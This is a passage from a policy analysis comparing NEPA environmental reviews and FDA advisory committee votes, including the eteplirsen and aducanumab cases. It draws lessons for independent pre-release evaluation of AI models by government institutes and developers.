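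Opponents argued that the Forest Service had to work out a plan to protect the deer and the valley's air before approving the ski resort. The justices unanimously disagreed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency could have decided that skiing justified losing the entire herd, after studying the loss properly. NEPA, he wrote, prohibits "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". The resort was never built, even though the Forest Service won the case.

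Stevens also offered two reasons why such a law might be worth having. He thought that the procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", and that a published statement gives the public "assurance" that the agency has considered the environment. That assurance is a legitimation effect, and *Robertson* shows how it can become false reassurance. Readers of the Forest Service's statement could learn that state biologists expected the herd to lose half its deer, but someone who heard only that the agency had completed an environmental review might have assumed that the deer would be fine.

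### The railway case and "substantial deference"

The latest of these cases, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that a group of counties wanted to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Its impact statement filled over 3,600 pages, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that all but 600 of those were supporting material. The Board approved the railway in December 2021.

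Eagle County in Colorado, which expected more oil trains, sued along with several environmental groups. They argued that the Board had not fully analysed the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The D.C. Circuit agreed and annulled the approval in 2023. In May 2025 all eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on a narrower ground. In their view, the Board could not legally refuse a railway over the oil it would carry, so a study of drilling and refining could not have informed its decision.

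Kavanaugh's opinion told judges to give agencies "substantial deference". An agency may decide how long and detailed a study should be, which alternatives are realistic and which indirect effects to include, and judges should accept any choice within a broad range of reasonable ones. The agency need not study separate projects that its own project would encourage, such as new oil wells beside a railway. The opinion also weakened the penalty for a poor study. The Harvard Law Review's case note, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), explains that a project can go ahead despite a deficient study unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused it after a better one.

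Lawyers disagree about how much of the ruling is new. In the panel discussion *The Future of NEPA Review* (Page, Pidot and colleagues, 2025), Justin Pidot, a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, argued that much of the opinion restates old rules. Fred Wagner, who had represented the railway's supporters, expected lawyers to cite it for decades. James McElfish, who has trained agencies in the procedure, pointed out that the Court still expects agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects, a phrase judges have used since the 1970s. The D.C. Circuit has since treated the ruling as a sharp change, concluding that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be (quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers).

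The agencies' win rate in court does not settle whether the law has moved in their favour. Agencies won about 80 per cent of NEPA appeals from 2013 to 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, and over 80 per cent of the 44 later rulings that the law firm WilmerHale analysed in *One Year After Seven County* (2026). *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, found that agencies won 92 per cent of the appeals decided in 2025 after the Supreme Court's ruling, but that covers only about a dozen cases. The types of case may also have changed. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) reports that environmental groups have become more cautious about suing. If they drop the cases they would now lose, the agencies' win rate could stay the same even though the law has moved a long way in their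 favour.

### Why agencies worried about a bad study

People can challenge an impact study in court under a general statute on government decisions, which lets judges set aside an action that is arbitrary or capricious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, challengers commonly argue that the agency did no study, misjudged how serious an effect was, or failed to consider relevant information and comments. If the judge agrees, the agency must fix the study. The judge may also annul the approval or forbid work on the site in the meantime.

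The agency can then approve the same project again. But delay is expensive, particularly for a company that has borrowed money or hired contractors. The Utah counties had not begun building their railway when the Supreme Court ruled for them, almost three and a half years after the Board's approval. A lawsuit can therefore delay a project for years even when the study turns out to be adequate.

How common such lawsuits are depends on which projects one counts. Ruple and Race examined government data from 2001 to 2013 and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. Most of those decisions concerned routine actions that nobody would bother to challenge. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of them in court before construction. The rate was 50 per cent for pipelines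 and nearly two-thirds for solar energy projects.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* reports the outcomes of more than 1,400 cases. The institute campaigns for faster permitting, but its figures partly support both sides. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its analysis in 26 per cent of rulings. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years there.

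If opponents sue over 28 per cent of large projects and win 26 per cent of the time, the chance that a court will order a new analysis is about 7 per cent. For an average NEPA decision, with a one-in-450 chance of a lawsuit, the chance is about one in 1,700. These estimates are rough because the datasets cover different years and projects, and some projects attract several lawsuits. They still suggest that fear of the courts should have changed agencies' behaviour mainly on large, disputed projects. Even there, the likely delay from a lawsuit may have mattered more than the risk of losing.

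A success rate of 26 per cent is also weak evidence of how much good the lawsuits did. The Breakthrough Institute had argued that most suits don't substantively change the projects they target. The law professor Eric Biber replied in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that the institute had looked only at projects that ended up in court. An agency that fears a lawsuit may improve a project so that nobody sues, and the data would not include that project. Biber added that the threat of litigation might equally make projects worse.

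Agencies can also respond to the threat of a lawsuit by improving the document without changing the project. Bennon and Wilson, in a passage reprinted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), call this "litigation proofing" and blame it for studies that run to thousands of pages. Judges mostly defer to an agency's view of the science but check that it followed the procedure, so a cautious agency covers every topic that a plaintiff might raise. Congress set page limits in 2023, yet the Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that 35 per cent of later impact statements on energy projects still exceeded 300 pages. Some of that length may reflect careful environmental analysis. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their analysis were sued at a higher rate. This could be because hasty studies were worse, or because careful agencies settled more disputes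 before anyone sued.

### Evidence that the studies changed projects

The best-known case for NEPA's influence is *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) by the political scientist Serge Taylor, who studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Both had long employed mainly people who wanted to cut timber or build dams. To write impact statements, they had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists, who then argued for changes from inside. These specialists had little formal power, but they could warn an engineer that a judge might reject the study. In Taylor's account, they relied on outside environmental groups to make that threat real, and the groups relied on the information in the specialists' written work.

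Taylor's account explains how a review might change a decision without a veto, and it fits the history of *Calvert Cliffs*. It is weaker evidence of how often this happened. Taylor studied two agencies while public concern about the environment was rising and Congress was passing stricter laws on water and endangered species. Some of the changes he attributed to impact statements might have happened anyway.

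In "Toward a Smarter NEPA" (2002), the law professor Bradley Karkkainen looked for NEPA's influence in projects that never received a full impact statement, and drew attention to the growing use of mitigated findings of no significant impact. Suppose a road would destroy a wetland. The agency can take several years to write a full statement, or it can move the road, issue a short assessment and start building. If it moves the road to avoid the burden of a full statement, NEPA has protected the wetland. Since agencies write many more assessments than full statements, this may be how the law has done the most good.

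Karkkainen was less confident that agencies kept their promises. NEPA did not generally require anyone to check afterwards whether, for example, a new route had spared a wetland. An agency could avoid the full procedure by predicting that a measure would work, and never find out that it had failed. The paperwork for a mitigated finding would look much the same whether the agency had improved the project or only described it more optimistically.

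Comparing early and late versions of a project gives more direct evidence. In "NEPA - Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate" (2016), John Ruple and Mark Capone compared the predicted impacts of oil and gas developments on federal land in the western United States, as companies originally proposed them and as the government approved them after an impact statement. The approved plans were generally predicted to do less damage. This is good evidence that projects changed during the review, but it does not prove that the review caused all of the change, because officials were also applying other environmental laws, and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more wells than it wants. The study also compared forecasts rather than measured impacts.

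In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared predictions from 29 impact statements with what happened afterwards. Many of the predictions were so vague that hardly any result could have contradicted them. This limits how much reassurance a statement can justify, even if the agency wrote it in good faith and changed the project because of it.

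### Evidence that the studies mainly justify projects

Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubted that procedure would change much. He strongly supported environmental lawsuits, and had drafted a Michigan law that let citizens ask a court to stop pollution itself, not just order a better study. In "The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA" (1973) he called faith in procedural reform "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He thought that officials who had already made up their minds would learn to write adequate statements and carry on. Sax was writing only three years after the Act came into force, before the specialists whom Taylor studied had had much time to gain influence. But agencies did become skilled at producing statements that survived in court, as he had predicted.

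Approval rates abroad seem to support him. Under Canada's 1992 environmental assessment law, federal officials reviewed several thousand projects in a typical year. Ministers refused very few, including the Whites Point quarry in 2007, the Kemess North mine in 2008 and the Prosperity mine in 2010. Unlike an agency that comments under NEPA, the Canadian government could refuse the permissions a project needed. Near-universal approval is therefore not limited to reviews without a veto.

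A high approval rate proves little about whether a review works. In one hypothetical country, companies plan 100 mines, abandon 20 after a preliminary study, redesign 50 others to avoid serious damage, and submit applications for the remaining 80, all of which the government approves. In another, companies plan 100 mines and change nothing, and the government approves them all. Both countries have an approval rate of 100 per cent, but only the first has an effective review. A low rate would be just as hard to interpret, since officials may be strict or companies may keep submitting hopeless plans.

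To tell the two countries apart, a researcher would need to know what the companies first intended. Biber recommends following every proposed project of a given type, including those nobody takes to court, and recording how many survive each stage. Even that would miss projects that companies never proposed because they expected trouble. All 355 projects in Bennon and Wilson's study had completed an impact statement, but fewer than half were in operation when the study ended. In an approval rate, the others would still count as successes for their developers, whatever had stopped or delayed them.

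Cathryn Clarke Murray and colleagues (2018), in "The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment", examined ten assessments from British Columbia, Canada. The assessors used numerical thresholds to decide whether an effect was significant for less than 10 per cent of the things they evaluated, such as fish populations. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, they still called it insignificant, giving reasons such as that the damage would be local or temporary, that the threshold was imprecise, or that conditions had already been bad before the project.

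Some of these arguments may have been right, and ten assessments from one province cannot represent the world. But an assessor who sets a limit and always excuses breaches of it is not using the limit to decide anything. A larger study by Gerald Singh and colleagues (2020), "Scientific Shortcomings in Environmental Impact Statements Internationally", covered seven countries and found that assessors rarely called effects significant. The researchers acknowledged that successful design could explain this, because a developer who has removed the serious harms should have few left to report. But they doubted this explanation because many assessments gave no clear justification for declaring that protective measures would be effective.

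These findings are the strongest evidence for the legitimation view, because they concern judgements that a reader would rely on. Few people can check an assessor's model of a fish population, but anybody can understand "not significant". The findings do not contradict Taylor or Karkkainen, because an agency may move a road away from a wetland and then understate the remaining harm. In that case, review has improved the project, but the public is still more reassured than it should be.

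### Can a review without a veto stop good projects?

The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) says that opponents of development have "weaponized" NEPA to delay permits. Industry lawyers make the same argument in Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, which cites a gold mine in Alaska that began production 17 years late because of NEPA reviews and lawsuits. If the law can cause such delays, it is hard to call it a mere ritual, but it can delay useful projects as well as harmful ones.

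The Breakthrough Institute's favourite example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of a California forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. The Forest Service issued a finding of no significant impact. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl, and in 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not looked hard enough at the effects on the owl's habitat or at alternatives. The judge halted the project until the agency supplied more information, and lifted the order in March 2018. The group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, California's largest recorded fire burned the whole area, including the owl's habitat.

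The case shows that a judge who insists on a better study can leave a forest worse protected in the meantime. But the institute itself concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay from the lawsuit contributed to the loss. More than two years passed between the end of the judge's order and the fire, though the appeal was pending for part of that time. The judge also considered the original study deficient, so a more careful assessment in 2012 might have avoided the dispute.

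Evidence from renewable energy gives the complaint broader support. Solar projects had the highest litigation rate in Bennon and Wilson's sample. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, which used a different sample, found challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed an impact statement. Judges usually sided with the government and the developers, but the developers had still lost time. Ruple and Race reply that many delays to infrastructure have nothing to do with NEPA, and that lawsuits are rare overall. Both points are fair, but the low overall rate is little help to solar developers, whose projects are challenged more often than average.

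Whoever has the money and motivation to sue has the power to delay a project, and they may not be defending the most valuable habitat or wildlife. One organisation took part in 28 per cent of the energy rulings in the Breakthrough data. A public official with a veto would at least have a duty to weigh a project's benefits, but a plaintiff under NEPA does not, and the judge is not allowed to decide whether the project should exist by weighing its benefits against its harm.

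### What carries over to AI testing

An AI developer's safety policy may contain something like NEPA's threshold of significance. If the developer judges that a model has crossed a certain level of capability, it must add expensive safeguards or postpone the release. That gives the developer a reason to make the model safer, but also a reason to decide that the model has not reached the threshold. The British Columbia study suggests that an evaluator should look for a result that exceeds a limit set in advance, followed by a new argument for why the result does not matter.

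Karkkainen's point about hidden influence also applies to evaluators of AI models. A developer may repair a model after an evaluator's private warning, and the public would then see a safe release and an apparently uneventful review. The number of releases that went ahead would be no better a measure of the evaluator's influence than Canada's approval rate is of its assessors' influence. Comparing the model before and after the warning would provide much better evidence, but somebody would have to keep a record of both versions.

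Unlike many AI evaluators, the wildlife officials in the ski resort case wrote their own comment, and the Forest Service had to respond to it in a public document. The agency's estimate of 15 per cent and the state's estimate of more than 50 per cent appeared side by side, so readers could see that the experts disagreed. When a developer can edit or withhold an evaluator's findings, readers may see only the equivalent of the lower figure. An AI company could accept a duty to respond to its evaluators without any change in the law.

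Court enforcement under NEPA does not extend to a private company's decision to release an AI model, because the law applies to decisions of the federal government. In Taylor's account, a biologist inside the Corps of Engineers could tell a superior that a weak study might delay the project by two years. An employee who wants a more thorough evaluation of an AI model can warn of bad publicity, or of a lawsuit if the model later does harm, but cannot warn that a court will annul the release because the evaluation was poor.

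NEPA reviews now have less backing from the courts, since judges accept thinner studies and are less willing to annul an approval when they find a fault. If agencies keep improving projects anyway, that would suggest that their specialists and habits can keep reviews effective without much help from the courts. If the improvements stop, voluntary AI evaluation will look weaker too, because it has never had that help. The rulings are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on projects.

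Timing would also be a problem if AI law copied NEPA's lawsuits. The median project in the Breakthrough data spent 19 months in court, which is tolerable for a railway that should last a century, but Anthropic released two successors to Claude Mythos 5 within six months. If a court took 19 months to rule that the evaluation of Mythos 5 was inadequate, Anthropic would already have replaced the model several times, unless the court had kept it off the market in the meantime.

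## What happened when the FDA overruled its advisers?

The state biologists who objected to the ski resort could hope for a lawsuit against the Forest Service, but an FDA advisory committee can't rely on the courts in the same way, because the agency breaks no law when it ignores a vote. However, the committee votes in public before the agency decides, so anyone can see when officials overrule it. They did so with eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, and later with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Eteplirsen sold well, while aducanumab's maker took it off the market within four years.

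### From a referral to a recorded vote

The FDA decides whether to consult a committee, and for most drugs it does not. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, it usually consults one about important new types of medicine and about drugs that many patients want but that may do little for them. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts more than 30 committees. Their members are mostly doctors and scientists, alongside people who represent patients and consumers. Officials check members' financial interests before a meeting and often add temporary members who know the disease. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings. The agency therefore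 has a good deal of influence over who takes part.

The FDA also writes the questions for its advisers. Shortly before the meeting, it publishes a briefing paper in which its scientists assess the company's data, and the company normally publishes a separate one. The FDA's paper can be openly critical. Two days before a meeting on Moderna's flu vaccine, agency scientists pointed out shortcomings in the evidence, according to *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026).

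At the meeting, the company and the agency's scientists present their cases, the members question them, and the public, including patients, can speak. The members then vote, usually yes or no, and explain their votes for the record. A 1972 law requires these meetings to be open, with rare exceptions. Afterwards the FDA makes its own decision, which can go against even a unanimous vote.

### How often the agency followed the vote

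The answer depends on which votes researchers count and how long they wait for the agency to act. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which advisers voted on drugs or medical devices. It compared the majority's answer to one question from each meeting with the FDA's later action. The two differed in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those the agency was stricter than its advisers.

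*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back against advice, so many of these disagreements were about timing. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed about products already on sale, the agency was usually less cautious than they were. It departed from the committee's advice after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures such as new warnings, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take the recommended step within a year.

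In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs, held from 2010 to 2021, and compared the votes with the FDA's actions up to November 2022. By then the agency had approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that received a positive vote and 33 per cent of those that received a negative one. Within one year of the vote, it had approved 85 and 12 per cent respectively.

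In the most recent count, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against its advisers' vote in three of seven cases in 2025. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and refused Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent. Seven votes are too few to show that the rate has changed, since at the older rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

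| | Votes compared | When the researchers stopped counting | Disagreement | Which way the FDA leaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376, on all medical products, 2008–2015 | One year after the vote | 22 per cent | Stricter in 62 of 83 cases |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | 215, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | 14 per cent | Stricter in 22 of 30 |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | 207, 2010–2021 | November 2022 | 12 per cent | More lenient in 20 of 25 |
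| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88, on drugs, 2017–2021 | One year after the vote | 15 per cent, counting ties as disagreement | No overall figure |
| Jefferies | 7, in 2025 | Early January 2026 | 43 per cent | More lenient in 2 of 3 |

The two rows for Daval and colleagues describe nearly the same drugs. After a year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers because it had not yet approved some drugs they voted for, but by 2022 it looks more lenient because it had approved drugs they voted against. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that Genevieve Kanter, a professor of public policy, concluded from the later figures that the agency seemed to be looking for reasons to approve. But approvals that followed a negative vote typically came almost two years later, and by then the company may have had better data.

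The FDA could have asked the committee to look at the new data, but it rarely did. It held second votes on only eight drugs in the whole period. Six had lost the first vote, all eight won the second, and the FDA approved them all.

### Agreement without influence

Some of the 88 per cent agreement between the FDA and its committees would be expected even if the agency ignored their votes. Committees supported 71 per cent of the 207 new drugs in the later comparison, and the agency eventually approved 78 per cent. If it had picked that many drugs at random, it would still have agreed with the committees about 62 per cent of the time.

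Most of the remaining agreement could arise because committee members and FDA officials read the same trial results. The members also read the officials' opinion of those results. If a trial plainly failed, both groups will oppose approval without either persuading the other. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may simply predict what the agency will do, or that the agency may set up a meeting to favour the decision it wants. The agency is able to do this because it chooses which drugs the committees review, the questions they answer and many of their members.

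Cases where agency scientists and advisers disagree in public are more informative. The FDA had twice rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment before it convened an advisory committee in July 2026. FDA scientists argued that the company had not clearly shown that the treatment worked. The committee voted 10 to 3 in the treatment's favour (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). The agency approved the drug a week later, and Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, credited the reversal to the agency's advisers, along with physicians and patients.

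That may be right, but the agency's leaders had changed as well. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned in May (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). If the new leaders already wanted to reverse the rejections, a committee's support would have been useful to them. When the FDA (2026) announced the approval, it mentioned "input from clinical experts and patient advocates". The outcome alone does not show whether the committee changed the decision or helped to justify it.

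### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and most die young. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about one in eight of them make a shortened version of the protein. All 12 boys in the main trial were taking the drug after the first 24 weeks, so the company had to compare how far they could walk with the records of untreated boys elsewhere. After about three and a half years of treatment, their muscles contained on average about 0.9 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin.

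The committee met in April 2016 in front of hundreds of patients and relatives, dozens of whom spoke. It voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective. It also considered accelerated approval, a lower standard that lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The members voted 7 to 6 that the dystrophin results did not meet that standard. One who voted no said he had come to believe that the drug worked but that the question was about something else, which suggests that whoever words the question can affect a vote that close.

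Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen, overruling both the advisers and the agency's own reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed against her decision and called it "a scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA granted accelerated approval that September.

Sarepta charged around $300,000 a year for a typical patient. The insurer Anthem at first refused to pay, and European regulators rejected the drug in 2018. Sales still reached about $300 million that year. The FDA had required another trial to confirm that patients benefited. The results were due in 2021, and Sarepta missed the deadline.

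### Aducanumab

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two identical trials with a total of about 3,300 patients. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed a larger set of the data and found that in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo. In the other trial, high-dose patients had done no better than the placebo group. Biogen worked closely with FDA staff to understand the difference, and applied for approval.

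The committee met in November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing paper instead of the usual separate ones, and it strongly favoured the drug. An FDA statistician's dissenting review appeared as an appendix. The main question was whether the successful trial could be the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, even though the other trial had failed. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

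In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, a change the agency now considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had never asked the committee about this, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Because this route to approval did not depend on the committee's answer to the question it was asked, the agency had not, strictly speaking, rejected that answer.

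Three members of the committee resigned within days of the approval. One of them, David Knopman, had sat out the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials. Another, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval decision probably the worst in recent US history. Kesselheim later co-wrote the 2023 study by Daval and colleagues, so an adviser the FDA had overruled helped write one of the main sources on how often the agency follows its advisers.

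The agency normally says little about why it has gone against a negative vote, but this time its drug centre explained itself at length in a published response to the committee's concerns. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that Daval and his co-authors described the response as a model for future disagreements.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval and published their findings in December 2022. Their staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in one year, and found that the agency had not properly documented all its contacts. They criticised the joint briefing paper and found that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review.

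By then Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, had made the drug almost unsaleable. In April 2022 it decided to pay for amyloid drugs with accelerated approval only when patients took them in a randomised trial. Biogen had set a price of 56,000 dollars a year for aducanumab and later halved it. The drug brought in less than 10 million dollars in 2021 and 2022 combined. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

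### Did the public "no" withhold legitimacy?

The vote on aducanumab did not stop the FDA from approving it, but it probably made the approval harder to accept. A hospital manager might struggle to interpret two contradictory trials, but could easily understand that none of the eleven experts had voted yes. Some large hospital systems, including the Cleveland Clinic, declined to give the drug to their patients. In the Flemish experiment on citizens' panels, too, a government that ignored its advisers lost more acceptance than one that had never consulted any.

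Other causes could explain much of the resistance. The evidence was weak, the price was high, and about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors and insurers would have learned all this anyway from the reviews that the FDA publishes after approving a drug. But the committee made the doubts public seven months before the approval, in a form that non-experts could follow.

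Biogen also developed a similar drug, lecanemab, with the Japanese company Eisai. In 2023 a committee voted 6 to 0 that a large trial had confirmed its benefit. The FDA granted full approval, and Medicare agreed to cover the drug for patients whose doctors entered them in a registry. Lecanemab's history does not settle the matter either, because the drug had both the committee support that aducanumab lacked and a clearly successful trial.

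Eteplirsen shows that a drug can succeed despite a negative vote. That vote was close, families wanted the drug badly, and no similar treatment existed. Insurers also had less freedom to refuse it. State Medicaid programmes, which cover many disabled children, generally have to pay for FDA-approved drugs, whereas Medicare may decline to pay for treatments it does not consider reasonable and necessary. A public objection seems to have the most effect when someone later in the process can still refuse the product. For an AI model, that could be a large customer or a government department that buys software.

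It is less certain whether such cases damage trust in the FDA itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* asserts that the public now sees the agency as biased towards approval. It bases its recommendations on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, who know the FDA well but do not represent the public.

### Expertise and reputation

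Political scientists have long suspected that the FDA consults committees partly to protect its own standing. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter attributed the agency's power over a wealthy industry to both its legal authority and its reputation among scientists, doctors and politicians. On this view, respected outside specialists are useful allies, because a company that attacks a decision has to attack them too. In *Making Policy Public* (2014), Susan Moffitt argued that officials gain most from volunteering for public scrutiny when a policy's success depends on people they do not control. Doctors who hear about a drug's risks at an open meeting may prescribe it more carefully, and the agency is less exposed to blame if something goes wrong.

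Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of advisers to the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, challenged the idea that advisers supply the facts and officials then make the policy. Deciding how much evidence is enough, for example, is partly a value judgment. Jasanoff described advisers and officials negotiating over where science ends and policy begins, and argued that opponents find it harder to attack whatever the two groups agree to call science.

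People who work with the committees sometimes say much the same. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) quotes Paul Romness, chief executive of the drug developer OS Therapies, as saying that the committees give the agency's decisions "a vital social license". *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some FDA staff thought the agency had held certain meetings for political cover instead of scientific discussion.

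The counterargument is that advisory committees know things the FDA does not. Califf, who sometimes disagreed with them as commissioner, told KFF Health News that it was extremely useful for FDA staff to hear other experts' views before making a final decision. The large share of temporary members supports him, since the agency would have less need to recruit specialists for each meeting if it wanted committees only for credibility.

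The two accounts are compatible, and the reputational benefit may depend on the expertise. Committees voted against 66 of the 219 new drugs they considered from 2010 to 2021. A favourable vote is valuable because committees quite often vote against approval, and because the result is public either way. Most AI evaluations end without a comparable verdict, so a developer can mention the evaluator without having passed anything.

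### When the agency stops asking

An advisory committee can embarrass the FDA only if the agency convenes it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55 per cent of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone before a committee, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. The reaction to aducanumab cannot have caused that decline, because the FDA approved the drug only in mid-2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become more selective or come to rely more on its own reviewers, and that the cost of meetings and the pandemic may have contributed.

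The FDA agreed with its advisers' votes at a roughly constant rate as the number of meetings fell. If officials had mainly been avoiding votes they expected to lose, that rate should have risen. The constant rate counts against that explanation, though not decisively, since the agency might also have stopped holding meetings on uncontroversial drugs.

In 2025 the FDA came close to making it official policy to avoid advisory committees. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September that he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that the meetings were redundant now that the FDA published its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that these letters explain a decision after it is made, whereas a committee can comment beforehand. Publishing rejection letters also doesn't tell patients about objections to drugs that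 the FDA approves, which is when they most need to hear them.

The agency held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. Lawrence reports that the drug centre had five directors that year: three supported the committees, one opposed them and one was sceptical. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, said the FDA told it to prepare for a meeting, then cancelled after the company had spent millions on preparations. The agency later rejected the treatment. Makary, the commissioner during this period, had called it "a slap in the face to science" when the FDA skipped its vaccine committee in 2022.

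The agency also found advisers who were less likely to disagree with it. In July 2025 it held an "expert panel" on hormone therapy for menopause, at which hand-picked speakers gave separate presentations and did not vote. Makary later said the decision to remove a prominent warning from these drugs was "based on" the panel. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports that Daval and Kesselheim argue such panels gain the legitimacy of an advisory committee without risking an unwelcome recommendation. They also think the panels may be illegal, though Kanter doubted that anybody had enough to gain from suing.

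Real committees are vulnerable to a similar problem. Agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. In July 2026 a committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to prepare certain peptides, unproven drugs that are popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the committee's members would include people who promote the products. The committee backed two of the peptides by 8 votes to 6, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. The margin was so narrow that the choice of members could have decided the result.

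Not consulting advisers also drew complaints, from drug companies and patient groups, and the FDA has partly changed course. In April 2026 it held its first committee meeting on a drug application in nine months. In July it held a meeting of the kind it had cancelled a year earlier, on deramiocel, Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The members voted 9 to 3 that Capricor had not shown that the treatment worked (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*), and the agency rejected it in November (Wu 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work. The acting commissioner who announced the search resigned two months later, so the policy may change again.

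It was awkward for the FDA to stop consulting its advisory committees because it had done so for decades. People noticed when the meetings stopped, and companies that had prepared for one could tell reporters that it had been cancelled. A 2007 law also requires the agency to give a reason whenever it approves a wholly new drug without consulting a committee, although the reasons have tended to be general. An AI developer that decides not to invite an evaluator usually doesn't have to cancel a public meeting or explain its decision.

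## What do the voluntary agreements let government AI institutes do?

The US and UK institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, in which developers grant access that no law requires. Both governments have announced these agreements in press releases but have published few of the terms. Outsiders therefore know fairly well what the institutes test, but much less about how long they have to test it, what they may publish, and how a developer can withdraw.

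### From a summit statement to signed agreements

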